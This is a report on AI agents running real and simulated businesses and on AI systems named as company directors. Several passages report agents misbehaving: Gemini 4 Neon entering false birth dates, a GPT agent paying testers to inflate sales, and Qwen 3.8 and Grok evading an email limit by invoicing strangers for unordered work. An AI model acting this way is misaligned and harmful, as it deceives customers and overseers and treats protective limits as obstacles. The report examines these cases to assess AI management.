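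Chen and colleagues have a more basic objection to this kind of test, which is that the language model playing the suppliers may reward an agent for promises that a real supplier would ignore. Some of the agent's earnings could therefore come from skill at persuading another AI. Their own simulation avoids this by using fixed rules for almost everything.

An older simulation did include people. In 2024, Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at the University of Cambridge had students and bank executives compete with OpenAI's GPT-4o at running a simulated car company. *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, their article in the *Harvard Business Review*, reports that GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures. But the simulated board dismissed GPT-4o sooner than it did the best students, because the model coped badly with shocks such as a collapse in demand. GPT-4o is now an old model, but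 its high profits and sudden failure look a lot like GPT-5.6 Sol's results at NovaMind.

### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, and dealt with customers over the company's messaging system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and also acted as its wholesalers, without telling Claudius that they were doing so.

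The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius, the AI running the shop, said only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a cola that employees could get free from a fridge next to the shop. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to the discounts but brought them back within days. The largest loss came from metal cubes, which it bought in quantity after an employee's joke and sold for less than it had paid.

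Anthropic's follow-up report *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop did much better. It expanded to New York and London, and losing weeks became rare. Anthropic had switched to newer versions of Claude and given Claudius better tools. The stock system now showed what each item had cost, a customer database tracked orders, and payment links let Claudius collect payment before ordering anything.

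Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash with the title of chief executive. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved more than 800 requests to treat a customer leniently, about eight times as many as it refused. It also doubled the store credits and tripled the number of refunds, which cost the shop the full price of an item rather than part of it. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite Cash.

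Procedures helped the shop more than the boss did. Anthropic instructed Claudius to check costs and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Previously, it had quoted a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the shop could now keep its promises without losing money on them.

The likely reason is that a procedure gives the agent a fact it was missing, while this boss could offer only a second opinion from the same underlying model. Suppose an agent at the parts distributor prices ten orders in every 100 below cost. A reviewer who misses one mistake in ten would let one of them through, but a reviewer with the same blind spot as the agent might let through all ten. If the agent had to look up the purchase price before making an offer, it would avoid most of the ten mistakes. Fama and Jensen wanted companies to separate proposing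 from approving, but the separation at Anthropic's shop was mostly nominal because both agents were too eager to please.

Anthropic had more success with a third agent, which divided the work with Claudius instead of adding a level of management. The new agent used its own tools to design and order T-shirts and other merchandise, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drinks.

It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, and its employees were getting bored with begging for discounts. Anthropic judged procedures to be among the most useful changes, but did not base this on a controlled comparison.

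The agents running the improved shop were still easy to fool. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius offered someone a security guard job at less than California's minimum wage. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, employees convinced Claudius that a colleague had been elected to the post, and the people overseeing the project had to take back control.

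### AI managers with human employees

Andon Labs has since opened two businesses in which AI supervises people. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent at each business, with agents below it that handle purchasing, logistics and messages to customers.

The San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, and stocked the shop with books, candles, prints and games. It also advertised for staff and interviewed them by phone, sometimes offering a job after a single call of five to 15 minutes. In some cases, it told applicants it was an AI only if they asked.

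Some of the AI's decisions were sensible. For example, it turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no experience in shops. Its poor decisions included ordering 1,000 covers for the staff toilet, putting the 999 spare ones on sale, and trying to hire a painter in Afghanistan to decorate the shopfront. The day after the opening, it lost the staff schedule and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

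*On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post in Luna's name, reports that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices, orders and schedules, mostly without human input. It says it turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. However, an agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and the shop's most serious decision so far depended heavily on people.

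That decision was to dismiss an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but went no further until Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and reconsider whether the employee was a good fit. It then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

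Luna therefore only proposed the dismissal, and only after a prompt. It was also hasty in finding a replacement. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview and may not have been qualified. Luna's main fault was neglect, not the ruthlessness that many people fear from an AI boss. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. One of the remaining employees told Pirate Wires (*The first human fired by AI*, 2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had, and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried that the shop made no money.

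Customers noticed the neglect too. In June, two doctors tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, but Luna had not authorized the employee on duty to take any payment, so the employee couldn't sell them the mugs on the spot. After about two weeks of emails and broken payment links, the mugs arrived in pieces.

The Stockholm café's manager is Mona, an AI that runs on Google's Gemini. According to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*, Mona obtained the permits, signed a three-year electricity contract, designed the menu, chose suppliers and hired staff. One barista thought the job advertisement was a joke because it appeared on April 1, but he took the job after a 30-minute interview with Mona.

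Mona ordered food that did not suit the café's kitchen or menu. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using an oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its stranger purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

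The café has lost most of its money. PBS's *The barista is human* reports sales of more than $5,700 in the weeks after it opened in mid-April, and Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that less than $5,000 of the original budget was left. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a visit in June, when a screen on the café's wall showed that the balance had fallen since March 15 from 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) to 18,486, a loss of 93.8%.

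These figures probably make Mona's daily management look worse than it was. A new café has to buy supplies and prepare its premises before it sells any coffee, and many cafés with human managers lose money in their first months. Without a similar human-run café for comparison, nobody can say how much of the loss was the AI's fault.

### Start-ups with real money

In late November 2026, Andon Labs let three of the most capable models found their own companies. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, lists 15 businesses, five per model, all of which lost money. They offered services such as printed funeral programs, next-day translations, and visits from Santa.

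In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a website, email and a way to take payments. Under the rules, it could not contact strangers to sell to them. It had to deliver within 24 hours, give refunds easily, and sell something that a customer could not get just by asking a chatbot.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
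|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned customers away. A model that did nothing would have lost no money and come first, so the ranking is a poor measure of which model runs a business best.

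Claude Fable 5.2's results are more informative. It seems to have been much closer to breaking even than its second place suggests. Its revenue and losses imply that it spent about $1,711 across its five businesses. According to Faisal, 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same spending would have brought in about $1,640, and the five businesses would have lost about $70 in total. This estimate assumes that the extra orders cost nothing to fulfill, and it leaves out the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs did not publish.

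The models also differed in honesty. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on registration forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to give a false birth date. Neon needed less help from people, partly because it used false birth dates, so a company that judged its agents only by how independently they worked might prefer the less honest model.

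Bottleneck Labs, another group that tests AI agents, set far fewer rules. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, it gave one agent $350 and 24 hours to grow the business behind an existing iPhone app with 61 users. The agent improved some of the code but could not get past the checks that advertising and social media sites use to block bots. It then paid $99.50 for 50 testers and set up the campaign to encourage them to buy the app, which would have made sales look better than they were. It changed the price six times and ended up giving the app away. The day brought five new users and no revenue. The agent's cash fell by only $99.50, much less than the headline loss of $447.

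In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Together they sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. Almost all were idle most of the time, and one paused for more than 40 hours in a row. Their purchases totaled about $360, and running the models cost about $2,800.

One of the seven, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, offered to check programmers' code for a fee. When its email providers blocked it for sending too many messages, it began sending invoices instead, because the payment company Stripe emails those itself. It billed strangers $12,350 in 50 invoices for work they never ordered. Grok 4.5 did the same on a smaller scale, bringing the total to $12,431. Bottleneck Labs stopped the agents after recipients complained, and canceled every invoice.

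Qwen had considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and concluded that it was a legitimate way to sell, since the recipients had already received a free report. This failure is more worrying than ordering too many eggs because the limit on emails existed to protect people from unwanted messages, and the agent treated it as a technical fault to work around. An explicit ban on contacting strangers, like the one in MMM-Bench, addresses this problem, but nobody can list in advance every bad idea an agent might have.

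### Would people have done better?

Almost none of these tests had a human control group. In June 2026, Petersson said that humans could hardly do better than AI at running vending machines. That is hard to reconcile with his own company's simulation, in which the estimated score for a good strategy was four times the best AI score three months later.

The remark is more plausible for real machines when wages are included. A person might choose better snacks than Claudius, but sales from an office fridge wouldn't cover her salary. For the same reason, AI could take over many small businesses without being especially good at running them.

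Petersson also has an interest in the answer. The businesses in MMM-Bench ran on Pion, a platform Andon Labs built for autonomous companies, so Andon Labs gains if people believe such companies work. It also benefits from amusing failures, because they attract attention. Barmann sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except to promote Andon Labs. But Andon Labs publishes results that make its agents look bad, which is a reason to take its figures seriously.

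### From a vending machine to a large company

The parts distributor has long-standing contracts, and garages order brake pads from it every week. If an AI chief executive did nothing for 77 hours, most of those orders would still come in. A new business has no such income, and very few human founders make a profit within three days either. The start-up tests may therefore understate how well AI would do at running an established company.

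An established company also has the procedures that Claudius lacked. The distributor already requires someone to check a supplier's price and a customer's credit, and an AI chief executive would inherit those rules along with the staff who know why they exist.

Other differences make a large company harder to run. Its new chief executive inherits employees who may disagree with her, resent her or hide bad news, and she has to choose between departments competing for the same money. At the shop and the café, the AI managers had only a handful of employees, whom they had hired themselves, and none of the tests required the agent to close a site or calm an angry union. The test most like a takeover was the iPhone app, which had users but no staff. Skyfall, the start-up whose agents run three small digital businesses, plans to buy a company and put an AI in charge of it, which would be a more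 realistic test.

The tests were also too short to judge strategy. The 500 days at NovaMind were simulated. Choosing the wrong supplier or neglecting a new product can take years to hurt a real company, and no agent has yet run one for that long.

Some of the failures would also occur in a larger company, though. Claudius believed people who lied to it, and a large company has far more employees, customers and suppliers with a reason to lie. Qwen reached strangers with only an email account and a payment service. If it had the distributor's customer list and trading history, its false invoices would look much more convincing, and some garages might pay them.

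The biggest gap in the evidence is how much people helped. Anthropic acknowledges that its agents needed a lot of human support, both to stock the shelves and to resolve problems with customers. At Andon Market, Andon Labs is the legal employer, and it prompted, reviewed and carried out the dismissal. Even in MMM-Bench, which according to Faisal allowed no human help, GPT-6.2 Astra asked for it 21 times, and the models passed some tasks to a person.

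None of these accounts gives the number of hours people spent helping. An hour a week would be less attention than most owners give a small shop, but forty hours would amount to an uncounted full-time human manager.

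## AI systems named as directors and chief executives

Since 2014, a handful of companies have named an AI system as a director or chief executive. Most of these systems only gave advice, and the law in many countries would not have let them be directors anyway. The title is therefore a poor guide to who makes the decisions, and an AI can also have power without one.

The table lists the best-known appointments and two related cases from 2026. An asterisk means the only evidence for a system is company publicity or brief secondhand reports.

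| System and company | What it did | Did it have a legal vote? | Who could overrule it? | What became of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL, Deep Knowledge Ventures (Hong Kong, 2014) | Rated biotech start-ups | Doubtful: the fund announced a vote, then described an observer | The human board members, by changing their own rule | The fund still praised it in 2019 |
| Alicia T*, Tieto (Finland, 2016) | Advised the leadership team of one business unit | No, because the team was not the company's board | The unit's managers | Unclear |
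| Tang Yu*, a NetDragon subsidiary (China, 2022) | Supported decisions as "rotating CEO" | No | Human executives | Unclear |
| Mika*, Dictador (rum producer, 2022) | Supported decisions as chief executive | No | Human executives | Unclear |
| Aiden Insight*, IHC (Abu Dhabi, 2024) | Analyzed data and followed board discussions | No, it was an observer | The directors | Unclear |
| SKAI, Samruk-Kazyna (Kazakhstan, 2025) | Analyzed documents and voted | Disputed | The human directors, and the state as sole shareholder | Still on the board, as a pilot |
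| MAIA*, Mubadala (Abu Dhabi, 2026) | Joined the investment committee | Unclear | Unclear | Too recent to judge |
| Board bot, Lloyds (Britain, 2026) | Helped with agendas and analysis | No, it has no seat | The directors | In use |

Albania also appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister in September 2025, according to BasisPoint Insight's *Can a Machine Fulfil a Director's Fiduciary Duty*.

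### From VITAL to SKAI

Deep Knowledge Ventures' *Deep Knowledge Venture's Appoints Intelligent Investment Analysis Software VITAL as Board Member* (2014) describes a program that searched databases of life science companies and predicted which investments would succeed. The venture capital fund gave the program, VITAL, an "equal vote" on investments and had already used it to inform two investments. The fund's Charles Groome admitted that "it's not what you'd call AI at this stage", according to Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board*.

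Three years later the fund's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, described VITAL's role differently. In an interview that Appier reposted as *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*, he said VITAL had "observer status", but that the board had agreed not to make any investment without its support.

The veto that Kaminskiy described gave VITAL more power than an ordinary vote would have. VITAL was the sixth member of the board. If all six voted and a tie counted as a refusal, its vote could block an investment only when the five people split three to two in favor. With a veto, it could block an investment that all five wanted. A veto also suited the software's abilities, because the fund had found patterns that predicted failure but few that predicted success. Kaminskiy credited VITAL with saving the fund from bankruptcy by keeping it out of overhyped projects. He had an interest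 in saying so, and checking the claim would require a list of the start-ups that VITAL rejected.

The next few appointments involved less power. Tieto, a Finnish IT company, announced in 2016 that an AI called Alicia T could vote in a business unit's leadership team, but such a vote has no standing in company law. In 2022 the Chinese gaming company NetDragon gave the title of chief executive to an AI called Tang Yu, and the rum producer Dictador gave it to one called Mika. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports that both AIs supported decision-making while human executives still made the major decisions. If so, both companies were at the first step, where AI assists staff, although the title they gave it belongs to the fourth.

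Commentators sometimes give these systems grander titles than the companies do. The investment company IHC gave Aiden Insight the position of "AI Observer", but *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* (Kole, 2024) called it an AI board member and a potential game changer. The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* lists the system's tasks as data analysis, risk assessment, help with strategic planning, tracking innovation, and monitoring ethics and compliance, all without a vote.

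SKAI has the strongest claim to be a director. In September 2025 the government of Kazakhstan, the sole shareholder of the sovereign wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna, elected it to the fund's board as an independent director. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), the system analyzes regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. It runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. A person who depended this heavily on the fund would struggle to qualify as independent. Because SKAI draws on the board's past decisions, it may also repeat the board's habits.

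*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) quotes the fund's chief executive as saying that SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting. The prime minister chaired that meeting, which reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* page lists seven people besides SKAI. If everyone votes, SKAI can affect the result only when the people split four to three, and then only by producing a tie. The Kazakhstan Stock Exchange's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) reported in May 2026 that the board consisted of "eight people", which matches the fund's list only if SKAI is counted as a person.

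The 2026 cases mostly involve AI that works closely with a board or committee. Early in the year, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, Mubadala, introduced MAIA as a member of its investment committee. In April, Lloyds became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, to acknowledge using an AI agent in its boardroom. Some boards may have privately given AI a formal role. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors for the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that he knew of boards that had given a bot a seat and a vote, though this was "very uncommon".

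### Why directors have to be human

Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many large American companies, requires every director to be "a natural person", meaning a human. Board Agenda's *No time to waste to regulate AI on the board* (2024) lists the United States, Britain and Australia among the places with this restriction.

Such rules exist partly because directors are personally answerable for what they do. If the parts distributor's board approved a ruinous takeover without reading the contract, a court could order the directors to pay damages or ban them from running companies. Neither would be a punishment for software. Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, also told Birchall that nobody can vouch that a bot is "fit and proper" to sit on a board.

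Kazakhstan has the same rule as Delaware. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, quotes Article 54(1) of its law on joint stock companies: "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person." The fund argued that a special law lets the state elect its directors. Ospanov replies that the special law determines who elects the directors but does not change who is eligible. According to Birchall, the country's financial regulator also considers the appointment illegal.

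SKAI's voting also raises practical problems. When directors of Kazakh companies vote without meeting, they return ballots that count toward a quorum. SKAI cannot sign a ballot, so an employee might have to sign for it. A court could regard that as delegating a director's duties, which is not allowed.

Even a symbolic appointment can create a legal risk, because a successful challenge could undo board decisions on matters such as large bond issues and the price of the fund's shares. Ospanov therefore advises companies that do business with the fund to ask for a written promise of compensation. A challenge seems unlikely, because it would have to come from a director who was absent or voted against the decision, or from the fund's only shareholder, the state, which appointed SKAI.

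The law is less strict about chief executives. Delaware lets a company decide what titles and duties its officers have, and only directors are required to be natural persons. But some duties still need a human. The chief executive of a company listed in the United States, for example, has to certify its financial reports.

The law restricts who may be a director much more than it restricts who makes the decisions. Under section 141(a), a Delaware company's business must be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. The distributor's directors could let an AI set prices, choose suppliers and plan the budget, as long as they directed it. They could also agree, as the directors working with VITAL did, never to buy a company unless the AI approved. Rules about who may be a director do not prevent what Board Agenda reports is Kole's main concern, that a board will come to rely on AI so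 heavily that the AI has a de facto veto.

### Do symbolic appointments matter?

Skeptics see these appointments as publicity that reveals nothing about delegation. In 2014, Gizmodo's *Venture Capital Firm Appoints Machine Intelligence As Board Member* said VITAL's appointment was probably an attempt to attract media attention. Fergana News, a Central Asian outlet, asked whether SKAI was "simply a publicity stunt". The fund had presented SKAI to Kazakhstan's president at a technology forum before the system had attended a board meeting.

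The systems' work also supports the skeptics. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* describes VITAL as "really just a faster data analyst" that made recommendations for people to weigh. Tang Yu and Mika seem to have had even less influence, and Aiden Insight was only an observer. A company that wanted to hand over decisions to an AI would have little reason to start by publicizing the AI's appointment.

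Alternatively, symbolic appointments may make AI authority familiar, so that a real transfer of power later seems less strange. Samruk-Kazyna is the best example. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes* describes the fund's plans to combine its AI agents into a single assistant and extend these services to the companies it owns. The assistant is also called SKAI, so employees at those companies may soon take advice from a system with the same name as a member of the fund's board. The fund wants 70% of management decisions to involve AI within two years.

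The 70% target is less dramatic than it sounds, because a decision would count even if a manager had only asked AI to summarize a memo. The plan also doesn't show that SKAI's seat on the board made anyone more willing to use AI, since the fund's enthusiasm for AI could explain both the seat and the plan.

Business leaders seem open to AI advice. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* (Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues, 2025) cites a poll of 500 chief executives in which 94% believed AI could give better counsel than at least one of their directors. One chief executive told a maker of boardroom software that he would replace a couple of his directors immediately, and asked for a price of half their pay because he wanted "to make them nervous". But these leaders might hold the same views even if no company had ever put an AI on its board. INSEAD's research found that most directors still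 regarded AI as peripheral to their work a decade after VITAL's appointment, which suggests that the publicity did not change boardrooms much.

On this evidence, publicity is the better explanation for most of the appointments, and VITAL's veto is the main exception. The familiarity argument is plausible but untested. A researcher could test it by comparing companies that gave an AI a title with similar companies that did not, and counting how many decisions each later handed over to AI.

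### Skyfall's plan to let AI run a company

In July 2026 Skyfall AI, the San Francisco start-up introduced earlier, offered to buy a small software business for up to $1 million, let AI run it, and double its revenue within six months. People would sign the purchase documents, set up the AI and the bank accounts, and file tax and regulatory forms. The AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations.

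BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026) reports that Skyfall was looking to buy a business that was run by its owner or had one to five workers, who would receive a "generous departure package". Co-founder Sam Pasupalak acknowledged that AI could not replicate some human skills, such as managing the relationships in a business. Buying a company and paying its staff to leave avoids most of that problem.

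UNLEASH (2026) criticized the plan because running a business worth under $1 million does not show that AI could run a large organization. A business that small has no middle managers to garble an instruction and no team that quietly ignores a policy. Skyfall seems to regard small businesses as a first step. According to Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, Pasupalak hoped to automate businesses worth tens of millions of dollars, perhaps as early as 2027.

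By November 9, Skyfall had bought three businesses and put its system, Steve, in charge of them. Stanciuc reports that one business's monthly revenue had risen by 127.7%, a second's was still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge. The first has already beaten the goal of doubling revenue. The second had been shrinking for five years, so stopping the decline may be an achievement in itself.

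Skyfall reported these results, and there is no comparison with similar businesses run by people. Growth of 127.7% could mean a rise from $1,000 a month to $2,277. A human buyer with fresh ideas and an advertising budget might have achieved the same growth.

Skyfall AI also gave people a much larger role in its November announcement than in July, when it described them as signing documents and filing taxes. The announcement called Steve "the world's first AI CEO" but left direction and critical decisions to a human owner. It also described the businesses as running autonomously and offered $2 million to buy five more.

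Steve's permissions are a better guide to its power than its title. Before Steve acts, a separate part of the system checks the type of decision, the cost and the effect on customers. Using the owner's rules and others learned over time, this part lets Steve act, lets Steve act and notify the owner, asks for approval, or blocks the action. An owner could let Steve refund up to $30 without asking. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, acting and notifying is level 7 and asking for approval is level 5, so two refunds on the same day can be at different levels.

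Steve can also rewrite its own code and instructions. When two of its agents kept handing a website update back and forth, it changed its rules so that a coordinating agent would settle such disputes. Skyfall says these changes have to stay within limits the owner sets.

Rocketable, a start-up in the Y Combinator accelerator, plans to buy software companies and run them with no human employees. Its founder thinks that current models are intelligent enough for most of the jobs, but that the tools to replace a software company's whole staff do not exist yet. He expects to develop these tools by buying larger and larger businesses.

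Whatever Steve's title, measuring its power requires knowing how much money it spends without approval and how often the owner rejects its proposals. Skyfall plans to publish a dashboard of Steve's decisions for each business, which could supply some of these figures.

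## Whether management is automated before or after frontline work

Skyfall puts an AI in charge of a business and has it do most of the staff's work at the same time. An established company will probably automate some jobs well before others, and there are reasonable arguments for starting with either management or frontline work. So far, companies whose staff work at computers seem to be hiring fewer junior employees, while ride-hailing and delivery companies have automated much of the supervision and kept the drivers.

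### Why managers might go first

Managers work mostly with language and information. The head of operations at the parts distributor reads reports, sits in meetings, writes emails and compares figures, and an AI agent can do much of this with the software the company already has. To replace the people who lift boxes of brake pads, the company would have to buy, install and repair robots at every warehouse.

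Executives also cost more per person. Suppose the distributor pays each of its five executives $400,000 a year, each of its 27 middle managers $120,000, and each of its 268 frontline staff $55,000. Replacing one executive would save as much as replacing about seven frontline workers. But the five executives cost $2 million in total, compared with $3.2 million for the middle managers and $14.7 million for the frontline staff. A system that can do one frontline job can often do 50 similar ones, so automating frontline work may save much more in total.

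Executives' pay is also a poor measure of how much their decisions can gain or lose for the company. An AI that chose better acquisitions than they do could earn the company many times their salaries, and one that chose worse acquisitions could bankrupt it.

### Herbert Simon on what people would keep

In his 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" (quoted in Langlois 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, forecast that machines would be able to do every job within 25 years. But he argued that how people used them would depend on comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it.

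Suppose, in Simon's example, that computers are 100 times faster than executives at making investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, with equally good results. An hour of computing then saves executives 100 hours on investment decisions but only ten on grievances. The company should give the investment decisions to the computers and the grievances to the executives, even though the computers are faster at both.

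This reason for leaving grievances to people holds only while computing is scarce. If an executive's time costs $200 an hour, an hour of computing spent on grievances would be worth $2,000, so a company that could buy as much computing as it wanted for less than $2,000 an hour would automate grievances too. AI agents usually cost far less than that. If people still handle grievances today, they do so for other reasons, such as employees wanting a person to hear them.

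Simon thought physical work would be harder to automate than thinking. He expected computers to match the brain's problem-solving within about ten years, but wrote that "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs". His dates were wrong by decades, but he has been roughly right about the order so far. AI agents now do long technical jobs at a computer, while robots that can handle varied physical work are still mostly being tested.

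A company can also automate physical work without a very capable robot. Simon pointed out that one can either build a machine that adapts to its surroundings or simplify the surroundings to suit the machine. Langlois gives the example of the railroad, where trains can cross rough country because people first laid flat track. The distributor could similarly put every part in a standard bin that a simple machine can fetch. People would then handle exceptions, such as a burst box or a mislabeled pallet.

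Simon thought companies would still have managers but would need less supervision. He expected people to keep planning for unusual events and designing products, processes and organizations. On this view, a supervisor's job is more likely to be automated than a chief executive's.

The history of middle management supports the same conclusion. Langlois quotes Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 account, in which companies created middle managers by handing down the parts of executives' work that could be reduced to a system. If Zuboff is right, middle managers have always done the part of management that is easiest to automate.

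### Why frontline work might go first

Frontline tasks are usually better specified and easier to check than management tasks. It is much harder to judge whether a manager has "improved purchasing" than whether a planner has kept brake pads in stock. Demirer, Horton and colleagues' model of task chains implies that quick checks also make it cheaper to give AI a long run of steps.

Individual frontline mistakes are also smaller than management mistakes. A bad order leaves a few hundred brake pads unsold, whereas a bad acquisition can ruin the company. But an agent with a fault in its forecasts may repeat a mistake across thousands of parts before anyone notices, while a person who misreads one order usually gets the next one right.

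The law requires a person to do some work at the top, such as serving as a director, and some work on the front line, such as signing a radiology report, but it does not require a person for planning inventory.

Managers decide whose jobs to automate, and few will start with their own. Leaders in the Conference Board's survey were far more likely to expect cuts among middle managers than among top executives, which could reflect self-interest or a fair judgment about which jobs are harder to automate. Middle managers have less power to protect themselves. Executives are not entirely safe either, because the board can dismiss them and the owners would keep the savings from automating their jobs.

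Most of these arguments apply more strongly to the planner than to the warehouse staff. The warehouse staff's work is easy to specify and check, but software alone can't do it. The distributor could therefore automate office clerks first, then the supervisors who schedule the warehouse, and finally the warehouse staff.

### Which occupations are exposed to AI

Economists call an occupation exposed to AI if AI could do or help with many of its tasks. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) produced one widely used measure by having the language model GPT-4 rate how susceptible tasks in an American occupational database were to automation by language models. Other measures use records of what people ask AI to do. The Anthropic Economic Index, for example, counts requests to Claude by task and separates those in which AI substitutes for a worker from those in which it complements one.

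*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) lists sales managers and financial managers among the jobs that people can do from home but that have relatively low exposure to AI. This suggests that management involves more than working with language and information. Therapists and lawyers are on the same list, which the paper explains by their need for human interaction. Bookkeeping clerks, receptionists and bank tellers have relatively high exposure.

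This is evidence that AI will automate office clerks' work before that of at least some managers, but it covers only two kinds of manager. The ratings also come from GPT-4, now an old model, and may understate what current agents can do. A high rating doesn't show whether AI will eliminate a job or make it easier. And because these measures concern software, they don't show when better robots will threaten warehouse jobs.

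### Fewer jobs for junior staff

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP to follow employment by age until June 2026. The records covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American employees at a fixed set of firms. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no similar pattern, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

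The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, while the rate at which young workers left or lost those jobs did not rise. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI as a substitute for workers. Where they used it as a complement, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced staff.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and several of their own checks weaken the case:

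- Comparing the most exposed occupations with the least exposed gives a relative decline of about 18 percentage points for young workers. Allowing for how many people in each occupation have a college degree cuts this to about nine. Education might be a separate cause, or it might be the reason AI affects these jobs, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.
- Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. Their relative employment has fallen by about 30 points since its peak in 2020, of which about 13 merely undid the boom.
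- A national survey shows a much smaller gap for 2022 to 2024, of 2.2 points compared with 13.2 in the payroll data, and its margin of error includes zero. ADP's sample contains more large firms and more exposed occupations than the economy as a whole.

Other researchers blame remote work, which may make it harder to train beginners. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found the link, so the results may differ because the data do.

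*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms instead of occupations. It uses online résumés and job advertisements covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. A firm counted as an adopter of generative AI if it had advertised for someone to build the technology into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025.

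Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. From early 2023 it fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment at the adopters kept growing with no break in its trend. Again, most of the fall came from slower hiring. Adopters also became less likely to list AI-exposed tasks in advertisements for junior jobs, but not for senior jobs.

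The decline began surprisingly early, in 2023, when AI could do far less office work than it can now. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If some of those firms were too optimistic about AI, they may have to start hiring juniors again.

Adopters are larger than other firms and differ in other ways. The pair tested whether rising interest rates could explain the result and found no evidence that they did. Their measure also misses firms whose employees use AI without an official project, which probably makes the estimated effect too small.

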